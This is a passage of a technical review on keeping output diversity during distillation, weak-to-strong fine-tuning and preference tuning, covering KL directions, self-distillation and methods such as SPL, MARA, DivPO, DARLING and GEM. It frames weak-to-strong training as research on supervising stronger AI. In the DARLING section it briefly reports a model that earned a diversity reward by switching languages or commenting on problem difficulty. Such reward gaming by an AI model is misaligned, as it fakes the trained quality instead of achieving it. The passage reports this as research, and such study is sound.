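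A teacher's output can also have high entropy that carries no useful information. Label smoothing trains a model on targets that take a small share of the probability, often 10%, from the correct answer and spread it evenly over all answers. With three answers, the target becomes 93.3% for the correct one and 3.3% for each of the others. A teacher that fitted these targets exactly would have an entropy of 0.29 nats, nearly twice the 0.15 of the 97/2/1 teacher. Yet it would give B and C the same probability on every input where A is correct, so its student would not learn which is the better runner-up. Smoothing may improve a teacher's calibration, but it adds the same entropy for every input and does not replace the information about alternatives in a base model's probabilities.

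A student can be less overconfident than its teacher. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) distilled image classifiers using mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Students of well-calibrated teachers kept the accuracy and calibration, and a student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher. The blended images probably helped because even an overconfident teacher spreads its probability across classes when it sees them. Text has no obvious equivalent of averaging two images, so the result may not transfer to language models.

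### Forward KL, reverse KL and training on samples

Cross-entropy to a soft label is forward KL divergence plus a constant. Some methods instead minimize the reverse divergence D(p‖q), where p is the student's distribution. Both divergences are zero only when the student matches the teacher, so minimizing either one can't restore variety that the teacher has lost. Forward KL is called "mass-covering" because it pushes the student to cover the teacher's distribution, but a 97/2/1 teacher puts only 3% of its probability outside A.

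The direction does change how quickly a student learns from different parts of the label. The reverse divergence has the gradient

∂D(p‖q)/∂z_i = p_i [log(p_i/q_i) − D(p‖q)]

The factor p_i makes the gradient small for any answer the student rarely gives. The table shows how one step of size 1 moves the logit of C, the least likely answer.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student at 50/30/20, teacher at 97/2/1 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
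| Student at 97/2/1, teacher at 50/30/20 | +0.19 | +0.04 |

Compared with forward KL, reverse KL makes a broad student begin to lose C twice as fast and a narrow student begin to recover it about a fifth as fast. A tuned student that learns from a base teacher through reverse KL could therefore stay narrow for a long time, even though the optimum is broad.

Many developers train on text sampled from the teacher because this is simpler than storing a probability for every token. Each sampled answer is a hard label, but the average gradient over many samples is the same as with the soft label. For example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* trained a model to predict whether it could answer a question, and approximated a soft label by sampling 30 answers. If 20 were correct, the training set contained 20 copies of the question marked as known and 10 marked as unknown.

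A small sample often misses rare answers. Ten samples from the base teacher miss answer C 11% of the time, and ten from the tuned teacher miss it 90% of the time. Top-p sampling can remove rare answers altogether. Adding more samples does not help much if several teachers concentrate on the same answers, as may have happened with the two related models that generated the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think.

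### Self-distillation on sampled demonstrations

A model can also act as its own teacher. In the method that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, the student makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks them. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with one of the correct attempts, called a demonstration, in its prompt. The student is trained to minimize the reverse KL divergence to the teacher at every token of its own attempts, which gives it far more detailed feedback than a single reward at the end.

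To analyse the method, Nicolicioiu and colleagues assume that the teacher is the fixed starting model π₀ with a demonstration d in its prompt, and they add a KL penalty towards π₀ with weight β. The student minimizes

E_d [D(π‖π₀(·|x, d))] + β D(π‖π₀(·|x))

Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

log π(y) = { E_d [log π₀(y|x, d)] + β log π₀(y|x) } / (1 + β) + constant

The optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the distributions with and without demonstrations. Nicolicioiu and colleagues rewrite it as

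π*(y) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp{ E_d [i(y; d)] / (1 + β) }, where i(y; d) = log [π₀(y|x, d) / π₀(y|x)]

The pointwise conditional mutual information, i(y; d), measures how much a demonstration raises the log-probability of an attempt. It plays the role that the reward does in KL-regularized reinforcement learning. A correct attempt gains more if it resembles the demonstrations the teacher usually sees, whereas equal rewards would leave the odds between correct attempts unchanged.

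Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and the model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of using the demonstrated solution by 4, so the teacher gives A 86% after a demonstration of A and 27% after a demonstration of B. Since 60% of the demonstrations show A, the optimum with β = 0 gives A 66%. If that model becomes the next teacher and supplies the next demonstrations, and this repeats, A rises to 76%, then 86%, then 95%. A penalty with β = 1 slows the first step to 63% but does not reverse it. Forward KL would use the ordinary average of the teacher's distributions and reach 62%, so in this example the direction of the divergence affects the speed more than the outcome.

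They first tested the prediction in a simulation with 100 actions in four equal blocks, two of which earned a reward. GRPO covered both rewarded blocks whenever β was above zero. At every β, self-distillation converged on the block that the model had slightly favoured at the start. The simulated teacher favoured actions close to the demonstration by design, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but cannot show that language models behave this way.

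The graph task described earlier provides that evidence. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 16,000 graphs in which some correct routes had 11 nodes and others 15, so the model could earn its reward by always taking the short ones. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, and it had the best pass@1 of all the methods on larger graphs where every route had 20 nodes. But its pass@k curves were nearly flat, and its 64 attempts covered the fewest kinds of route. On a harder set with a broken link on the routes to one of the two targets, the self-distilled models solved essentially nothing, because they had learned only the easy routes.

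On multiple-choice science questions, they trained two larger models and averaged the results over four subjects.

| | | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one attempt but worse with sixteen. Going from 1 to 16 attempts raised the Olmo model's score by 22 points under GRPO and 6 under self-distillation. On materials science, however, the self-distilled Olmo model was ahead at both 1 and 16 attempts. Part of GRPO's gain from extra attempts may also come from varied guessing. Averaging the losses from three teachers with different demonstrations did not raise pass@16 on average for either model.

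More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem either. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried several increasingly diverse sets of correct solutions from other models, and the students remained narrow with all of them. In the 60/40 example, an even mix of demonstrations would keep A at 60%, so demonstration frequency cannot be the whole explanation. The teacher may respond more strongly to demonstrations of familiar solutions. It also scores one token at a time, so it may underrate an unusual beginning that leads to a correct answer. The analysis does not cover the slowly changing teacher they used in practice, or teachers given other kinds of feedback, such as error messages from a program.

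### When a sharp teacher helps

A sharp label is better than a cautious one when the top answer is almost always right. Suppose one teacher assigns 0.98 probability to an answer and another assigns 0.70. A student that copies the 0.98 has the lower expected log loss only when the answer's true probability of being right is above 89%. On easy questions, a tuned model's top answer may well be right more often than that.

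Sharpness also helps a student too small to reproduce its teacher's full distribution. In a simulation by Cha and Cho, the data formed eight clusters and the student was a single bell curve. When trained on all the data, the student was centred in the empty space between the clusters, so most of its outputs resembled none of them. A teacher that concentrated on one region gave the student a target it could fit, and the student's outputs became realistic but left out most of the clusters. For a small model that only has to give one good answer, this may be the right choice.

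The number of samples users will draw also matters. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) compared image generators with faster students distilled from them. With one image per prompt, every student scored higher than its teacher, but with more images the teacher overtook the student in 16 of 20 comparisons. The exception was LCM-SDXL, which stayed ahead on all four benchmarks. It was trained to follow its teacher's generation process in fewer steps, and the paper concludes that the training objective determines how much coverage a student loses.

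## Base or tuned model as the reference when a strong model learns from weaker labels

Distillation usually assumes that the teacher is more capable than the student. In weak-to-strong fine-tuning, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, so copying them perfectly would waste much of the student's ability. Researchers use the method as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The student should learn from the correct labels but keep its own predictions where the labels are wrong, so its predictions before fine-tuning matter much more than in ordinary distillation.

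### Labels from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset and used its probabilities on the other half as soft labels. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also trained it on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

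PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, which the team converted to yes-or-no questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

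The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, although finding that point requires the correct labels. On chess puzzles, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning, so training on the weak labels had damaged an ability the model already had. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar effect in a mathematical model, where too much training on the teacher's labels can make a student forget a skill from pretraining.

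### A loss that sharpens the student

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on the language tasks was an auxiliary confidence loss. If w is the supervisor's probability that an answer is correct and p is the student's, the loss is

L = (1 − α) CE(w, p) + α CE(p̂, p)

where CE is the cross-entropy with its first argument as the target, and p̂ is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is equivalent to training on a single label, (1 − α)w + αp̂. Suppose the supervisor gives a correct answer 20%, the student gives it 60%, the threshold is 50% and α is 0.75, the value for the largest students. The target is then 80%, so the student becomes more confident even though the label disagrees with it.

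The same mechanism can override a good label. If the student gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and the supervisor gives it 80%, the training target for that answer is 20%. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training so that the supervisor's labels could have some effect first.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. The confidence loss was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. A simpler loss that only pushed probabilities away from 50% generally did less well in preliminary tests, so lower entropy alone probably does not explain the gain.

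The method also depends less on the student's overall confidence than its name suggests. The threshold changes with each batch so that exactly half of the examples are above it. An overconfident student would therefore get the same p̂ as a cautious one if both ranked the examples in the same order. The loss needs a student that ranks answers well, but dividing all the student's logits by the same temperature would not change the ranking or p̂.

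### Confident or unsure, right or wrong

The confidence loss has no fixed reference, because p̂ comes from the student as it changes. A KL penalty would instead hold the student to what the reference model believed before it saw any weak labels. For a yes-or-no question, suppose the student minimizes

D(p‖w) + β D(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is the reference's probability. As in self-distillation, the optimum is a weighted average, here of the two log-odds:

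logit p = (logit w + β logit p₀) / (1 + β)

A reference that assigns an answer 98% probability has log-odds of 3.9, nearly ten times the 0.4 of a reference that assigns it 60%, and influences the student that much more strongly. The table shows the student's final probability for the correct answer with β = 1, where labels assign that answer 80% probability when they are right and 20% when they are wrong.

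| | Reference favours the right answer | Reference favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (98% on its choice) | Right label: 93%. Wrong label: 78% | Right label: 22%. Wrong label: 7% |
| Unsure (60% on its choice) | Right label: 71%. Wrong label: 38% | Right label: 62%. Wrong label: 29% |

The student follows the label when the reference model is unsure, but follows the reference when it is confident and disagrees with the label. This keeps the student from learning incorrect labels if the reference is right, but also from learning correct ones if the reference is wrong. Ordinary cross-entropy with a forward KL penalty gives less extreme probabilities, but the student still favors the same answer in every case.

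Preference tuning can change both a model's entropy, which determines the row of the table, and its accuracy, which determines the column. In Huang and colleagues' test of Tulu 3, confident right answers and confident wrong answers both became more common, so a tuned reference would reject more bad labels and more good ones.

When the labels and the reference disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a confident reference helps if it is right in more than half of the disagreements. Suppose the labels are 70% accurate, the reference is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, they would disagree on 38 on average, and the reference would be right on 24 of those. Always following the reference would give 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for the labels. A reference that was confident only where it was right, and only slightly favoured its answer elsewhere,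 could bring the student to 94%, because the labels and the reference are both wrong on only 6% of questions.

This potential gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. If the supervisor and the reference both learned from similar preference data, they might share more errors, and a KL penalty can't correct an error that both make.

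The formula treats every question separately, but a real student can learn a general rule from many labels and apply it to other questions. Burns and colleagues tested something close to the formula, with a target proportional to the product of the supervisor's probabilities and the student's current probabilities, rather than those of a fixed reference. This target beat ordinary training on two language tasks but did worse than the confidence loss. They also tried restricting the student's weight changes to low-rank updates and found no improvement. It is therefore uncertain how much a penalty on the student's outputs would help.

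### The case for each reference

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a base reference is usually better calibrated than a tuned one, so it is less likely to override a good label because of misplaced confidence. Its probabilities also don't reflect a reward from earlier preference tuning. If earlier raters liked polished answers, a tuned reference might work against a weak label that marks a polished answer as wrong.

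A tuned reference, on the other hand, usually follows the task instructions. Suppose a base model prompted for a verdict gives "true" and "false" a combined probability of only 20%, with the rest on other continuations. A student that always answers in the required format then has a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats from this reference, whatever its verdicts. Raising "true" from 60% to 80% of the probability on the two verdicts adds only 0.09 nats. With a tuned reference that uses the format 99% of the time, the format accounts for just 0.01 nats.

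Developers can remove most of this disadvantage by rescaling the probabilities of the two verdicts to sum to 1 and computing the penalty over those alone. Burns and colleagues restricted their models similarly by replacing each model's output layer with one that had only two outputs. The argument from format is stronger for free text, where nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance.

Whether a tuned model is also more accurate depends on the task and the model's size. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world distributions, found that tuned models matched or beat their base models in every family. Some scores rose from zero, which suggests the base models failed to give a usable answer.

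*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found more mixed results in mathematics. Tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2% on Math-500, a set of competition problems. But on GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model scored 95.4% and its tuned version 91.5%. The GSM8K scores are pass@20, which favours varied attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt is more relevant for choosing a reference model, because a KL penalty depends on the probability of each answer.

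### Comparisons of starting models

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) compares starting models directly, though with a reward model instead of a weak supervisor. The method samples several responses to each prompt, fine-tunes the language model on the one that the reward model scores highest, and repeats. A forward KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The experiments covered penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.5, with five runs at each setting. Training started from either the base model LLaMA-7B or a version of it fine-tuned on 12,379 example responses. Starting from the fine-tuned version gave both high reward and varied responses over a wider range of coefficients, so developers would not have to tune the penalty as precisely.

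This result supports using a reference model that has learned to follow instructions, but it provides little evidence about a preference-tuned one, because the better starting model had been through SFT only. The reference changed along with the starting point, so either could explain the result. The study's diversity measure counted shared wording between responses to different prompts, so it captured across-input diversity but not per-input diversity.

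Mukobi and colleagues' third starting model was closer to a preference-tuned one, because they had fine-tuned it on 49,516 responses that people preferred to an alternative. Further training raised its reward only slightly, and its final reward was well below that of the models first fine-tuned on ordinary example responses. A narrower starting distribution might explain this, but so might other differences between the two datasets.

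Their calibration results also complicate the case for base models. On MMLU, the mean squared calibration error was 0.021 for LLaMA-7B and 0.008 for the version trained on example responses. RLHF then raised it to 0.010, while their own method lowered it to 0.005. The base model never gave any answer a probability above 90%. Some fine-tuning can improve calibration, although tuned models were less well calibrated than base models in most of the larger comparisons.

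In a related weak-to-strong comparison, Burns and colleagues trained a student to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations before training it to predict preferences between the responses. The text included the responses people had ranked worst, but not the rankings. This extra step raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model that had the same preparation. It made the student familiar with the material without teaching it which responses to prefer, so the student was still a base model with more pretraining. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, which could have taught the student more than the format.

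Both comparisons therefore favour a student that knows the kind of text it has to judge, and neither shows that it needs preference tuning.

### What later weak-to-strong studies varied

High entropy alone does not make a good starting model. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo models. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, and this ability appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. A model early in pretraining spreads its probability widely because it has learned little. In the two-by-two table, it would be unsure in nearly every case, so the weak label would nearly always determine the outcome.

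In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared forward and reverse KL divergence between the student and the weak label. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters to predict which response people preferred. In all 12 GPT-2 settings, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL. They argue that reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions and ignore noise in the less likely classes.

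With only two classes, the second probability follows from the first, so there is no separate noise to ignore. A simpler explanation is the size of the gradients. For a student at 50%, a label of 98% produces a gradient about five times as large as a label of 60% does under forward KL, and nearly ten times as large under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore gives confident labels more weight, which helps if they are more often right.

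The paper also tested reverse cross-entropy, which matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12 settings. Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy, so minimizing it also makes the student more confident. For a single question, its optimum puts all the probability on the supervisor's preferred answer. The confidence loss also sharpens the student, but mainly towards the student's own answer. Both losses can improve accuracy, so it is hard to argue that low entropy is harmful in itself. However, the paper warns that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise in the labels, and its experiments used only small models and two datasets.

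Several methods try to judge which labels to trust, an alternative to holding the student close to a reference:

- *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows the answer, and uses weak labels selectively on that basis. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, this worked better than always using the weak labels.
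- *Trust Functions* (2026) instead predicts which weak labels are correct, using a small set of questions with known answers, and trains the student only on the labels it trusts most.
- *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives confident weak labels more weight in DPO. On four sets of forum questions, its students beat an SFT baseline 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 55.8% without the weighting. On two of the four, the larger student did better without it.

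Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from a tuned supervisor, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Anthropic chose the pair because the two models differed greatly in performance, the supervisor was better than chance and both were small enough for quick experiments. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and a group of Claude models then reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the gains vanished in production. The experiment was not designed to test the choice of a base student, and without a tuned student for comparison, it does not show whether one would have learned more or less.

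### Separating entropy from accuracy

No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to vary the reference model's entropy while keeping its accuracy fixed. Comparing a base reference with a tuned one would not isolate the effect of entropy, because the two also differ in accuracy, format and inherited preferences.

A better experiment would start every student from the same weights, use the same weak labels, and vary only the reference probabilities in the KL penalty. Researchers could store each reference model's probabilities for the possible answers in advance. They would then use temperature to sharpen the base model's probabilities until their average entropy matched the tuned model's, and to soften the tuned model's probabilities until their average entropy matched the base model's. Temperature does not change a model's top answer, so the original and adjusted versions of each reference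 would have the same accuracy.

The experiment would also have to vary β, because at a single β a sharper reference would act like a stronger penalty. In the log-odds formula, dividing the reference's log-odds by a temperature T has the same effect on which answer is more likely as dividing β by T. If the original and sharpened base references reached the same accuracy at their best values of β, overall entropy would matter only because it changes the strength of the penalty.

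A further version could test whether the reference is confident on the right questions. Researchers would keep its top answer to each question but shuffle its confidence levels between questions, which leaves accuracy and average entropy unchanged. If students did worse with the shuffled reference, they must have been using the information in its confidence. Reporting the results separately for each cell of the two-by-two table would show whether a reference had blocked bad labels or good ones.

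Olmo 3 would suit this experiment because its tuned models share one base model but kept very different amounts of its diversity. The researchers could also calculate the formula's predictions before training, and any difference between the predictions and the results would show how much the students had generalized from the labels.

Yes-or-no questions have only one right answer, so they cannot show what happens to the variety of a model's answers. To measure that, researchers would need to repeat the experiment on open-ended requests, train the students on a weak model's preferences between responses, and count how many different useful answers each student still gives.

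## Methods that keep or restore diversity

Developers can make a model's outputs more diverse by changing the training objective, the data, the reference model or the way people sample from the trained model. These changes address different causes of diversity loss, so a method that removes one cause may leave the others in place.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference

Slocum and colleagues give the KL penalty's two parts, entropy and closeness to the reference, separate weights in Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which maximizes

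E[r] + α H(π) + β Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

Setting α equal to β gives the standard objective. The optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

so α alone determines how strongly a difference in reward separates two answers. In the earlier example with a 60% majority for A, an even reference and β = 0.1, raising α to 0.2 lowers A's share from 98% to 88%, and α = 1 brings it to exactly 60%. A larger α also weakens a lopsided reference. If the reference gives A 90% but 60% of raters prefer B, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give B 55%, compared with 14% under the standard objective at β = 1.

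SPL's optimum is the standard optimum with a temperature of α/β applied to whole responses. Slocum and colleagues point out that this "global temperature" preserves the ranking of responses by probability, whereas ordinary temperature, applied to each token, can change it. Suppose a model begins an answer with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. Y always leads to one good answer. X leads to another good answer 80% of the time, and otherwise to one of 200 equally likely faulty answers.

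| | Good answer after X | Good answer after Y | All faulty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Token temperature of 2 | 7% | 45% | 48% |
| Global temperature of 2 | 11% | 10% | 79% |

Global temperature preserves the order, but here it produces even more faulty answers because it raises the probability of 200 unlikely responses at once. Preserving the order therefore cannot explain why SPL's text degraded less than DPO's at high temperatures. One possible reason is that the SPL loss, like DPO's, compares only responses in the dataset, so training may never make faulty responses as likely as the formula implies.

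Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct at global temperatures from 1 to 11 and plotted each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine comparisons. In six of them, it also beat DPO with top-p, top-k and min-p sampling, which cut off unlikely tokens. Quality still fell when α was large.

In mathematics, standard DPO did best on the easier problems. On hard grade-school problems, which a similar model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, SPL's accuracy with 128 attempts was 10% higher than DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's accuracy with 128.

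Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model. Their "preference matching" regularizer adds −log π(y) to the reward of each response, and the average of this term is the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is then proportional to exp(r), so if 60% of people prefer A, it produces A 60% of the time, regardless of the probability the reference model gave A. This is SPL with α = 1 and β = 0. Because an entropy bonus alone made a small model's text unreadable, they apply the regularizer only to responses that resemble natural language.

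With this restriction, the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF. For OPT-1.3B, it was 0.68 instead of 1.16. The method directly targets this divergence, so a lower value does not show that readers would find the text good or more varied.

### A bonus for unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the reward instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one that the reference makes most likely as an anchor, z. Answers below the threshold keep their reward, and every good answer y receives

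R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

In the formula for the optimum, the bonus exactly cancels the reference probability, so all good answers become equally likely. For example, suppose the reference model gives three good answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%. With β = 0.1, B gets a bonus of 0.39 and C gets 0.46, and the optimum gives each answer a probability of one third.

MARA gives its largest bonus to the least likely text that passes the threshold, which makes errors in the reward model more harmful. If the log-probabilities of two 200-token responses differ by 0.05 nats per token, their bonuses differ by 1.0 at β = 0.1, as much as the usual reward gap between a correct and an incorrect answer. The method also equalizes probability across texts rather than ideas, so an idea with many possible phrasings still gets more probability than an idea with few.

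When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer with either 1 or 2, many MARA runs learned to give both numbers almost equally often, whereas nearly every standard run collapsed to a single number. The effect was smaller on open-ended requests. For that experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and evaluated it on creative ones, with a different reward model for each. The table compares MARA with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and RLOO.

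| | Training reward | Separate reward | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.9 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.4 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.3 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA barely lowered the training reward and scored higher on the separate reward. However, the reverse KL version's gain in distinct answers could be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 0.25. Standard training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, and no method brought embedding diversity back to its starting level. In a drug-discovery test, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules, but the variety of their structures stayed about the same.

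### Preference data and rewards that favour variety

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes how training pairs are chosen. The model writes many responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Responses near the top of the score range form one pool, and those near the bottom form another, with a setting called ρ controlling how much of the range each pool covers. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the top pool contains responses that score at least 7, and the bottom pool contains those that score at most 3. The most unusual response in the top pool becomes the preferred response in the training pair, and the least unusual one in the bottom pool becomes the rejected response. A response can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the samples, or because another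 language model rates it as different.

In an experiment that asked models to generate random people, an average of 24% of the names, cities and occupations in the starting model's valid outputs were distinct. DPO with freshly generated pairs cut this to 9%, and DivPO raised it to 54% with no loss of measured quality. Every training and test example used the same prompt, so the result is little evidence of how either method would affect diversity on new prompts.

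They also asked the models for five keywords for a story with a given title. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, and their reward was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model wrote full stories from the keywords, DivPO's advantage in distinct words shrank to 15%, and the reward was 2% lower. The advantage shrank partly because any two stories share many ordinary words. Larger values of ρ gave more variety but lowered the stories' reward below the starting model's.

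*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DARLING, an online method that rewards diversity as well as quality. For each prompt, the model generates eight responses, and a classifier identifies which of them are equivalent. A response's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it. DARLING rescales this share to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the quality reward. If five of the eight responses make the same joke, each has a diversity of 3/7 before rescaling, while a joke that appears once has a diversity of 1.

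The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o. The last column is the *NoveltyBench* count of distinct answers.

| | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without normalization | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING has the best score in both columns, but it also drops the step in which GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. That division magnifies trivial differences between similar responses. Dropping it from GRPO without adding the diversity reward gives more than half of the improvement in win rate but adds little diversity, so the diversity reward is the main reason for the higher count.

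The count probably overstates how much variety users would notice, because Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels that *NoveltyBench* uses for its own classifier. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING's win rate was 31.1% and GRPO's was 33.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

Results on mathematics are better evidence because a program checks the answers. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DARLING averaged 26.9% on four competition benchmarks with one attempt per problem and 61.0% with 128 attempts, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% when trained with GRPO. The choice of diversity measure mattered a great deal. When Li, Zhang and colleagues instead rewarded unusual four-word sequences, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty.

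### Supervised fine-tuning that spares alternatives

SFT on a single example raises the logit of the next token in the example and lowers the logit of every other token by that token's probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that this penalizes good alternatives too. If the example reads "I like coffee", training makes "tea" less likely. Their method, GEM, lowers the other logits in proportion to a sharpened copy of the model's distribution:

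q_j ∝ p_j^(1/s)

The GEM experiments use s = 0.7. With this setting, GEM lowers the logits of unlikely tokens less than ordinary SFT does, and training slows down sooner. When the model gives the training example's token a probability of 90% and one alternative 10%, ordinary SFT lowers the alternative's logit by 0.10 per unit step and GEM lowers it by 0.04.

If the fine-tuning data follow a distribution d, GEM's optimum is proportional to d^s, which is equivalent to flattening d with a temperature of about 1.4. Data split 97/2/1 would give a model whose outputs split 90/6/4. This could correct for data that are too narrow, such as answers from a single teacher model. If the data already have the right variety, as with the human survey answers Skobelev and colleagues used, GEM's optimum would be more varied than people's actual answers.

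Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GEM and with ordinary SFT, using chat data similar to what developers use for assistants. Output entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with SFT. The model solved 82.5% of HumanEval programming problems within 100 attempts after GEM, compared with 75.5% after SFT. Direct generation scored almost the same under both methods, at 32.6% and 32.7% for code and 24.9% and 24.5% for chat. The model also kept more of its earlier knowledge with GEM. Its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 points with SFT.

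Of the training methods covered here, GEM has the smallest measured drawback. Later preference tuning can still reduce the diversity of a GEM-trained model's outputs, but the model would serve as a more diverse reference for that tuning.

### Forward KL and divergences in between

A forward KL penalty can still lead to collapse, but it leaves minority answers more probability than a reverse penalty does. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the forward penalty to keep training a model on its old answers, as an SFT loss on responses from the starting model. Developers can sample these responses once, before training, so they do not need to run the starting model alongside the new one. The paper also tests Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

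*The Choice of Divergence* tests Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. It reports higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO and less forgetting on other tasks. Its mathematics results conflict with those of *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, which favoured reverse KL. The source of the samples could matter as much as the direction of the penalty, because stored responses continue to expose a model to solutions that it has stopped producing and that are therefore missing from its own samples.

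Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, start from an explicit target. They take the starting model's distribution, remove the incorrect answers and rescale the rest:

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) v(y)

where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They then train the model towards p with a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. (This α has nothing to do with the one in SPL.) Each response receives the reward

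min{ [p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1, M }

where M is a cap that keeps very large values from destabilizing training.

Suppose answers A and C are both correct. The target gives them probabilities of 71% and 29%, but the model currently gives them 90% and 10%. At α = 0.5, A's reward is −0.11 and C's is 0.70, so training moves probability back to C. At α = 0.99, both rewards are within about 0.01 of zero, while an incorrect answer gets −1. Training then favors correct answers over incorrect ones but hardly distinguishes A from C, much as standard reinforcement learning does.

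Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify each step. Low values of α gave the best coverage (the share of theorems proved within 256 attempts), while high values gave the best results on the first attempt. The test set had only 200 theorems, so one percentage point of coverage is two theorems.

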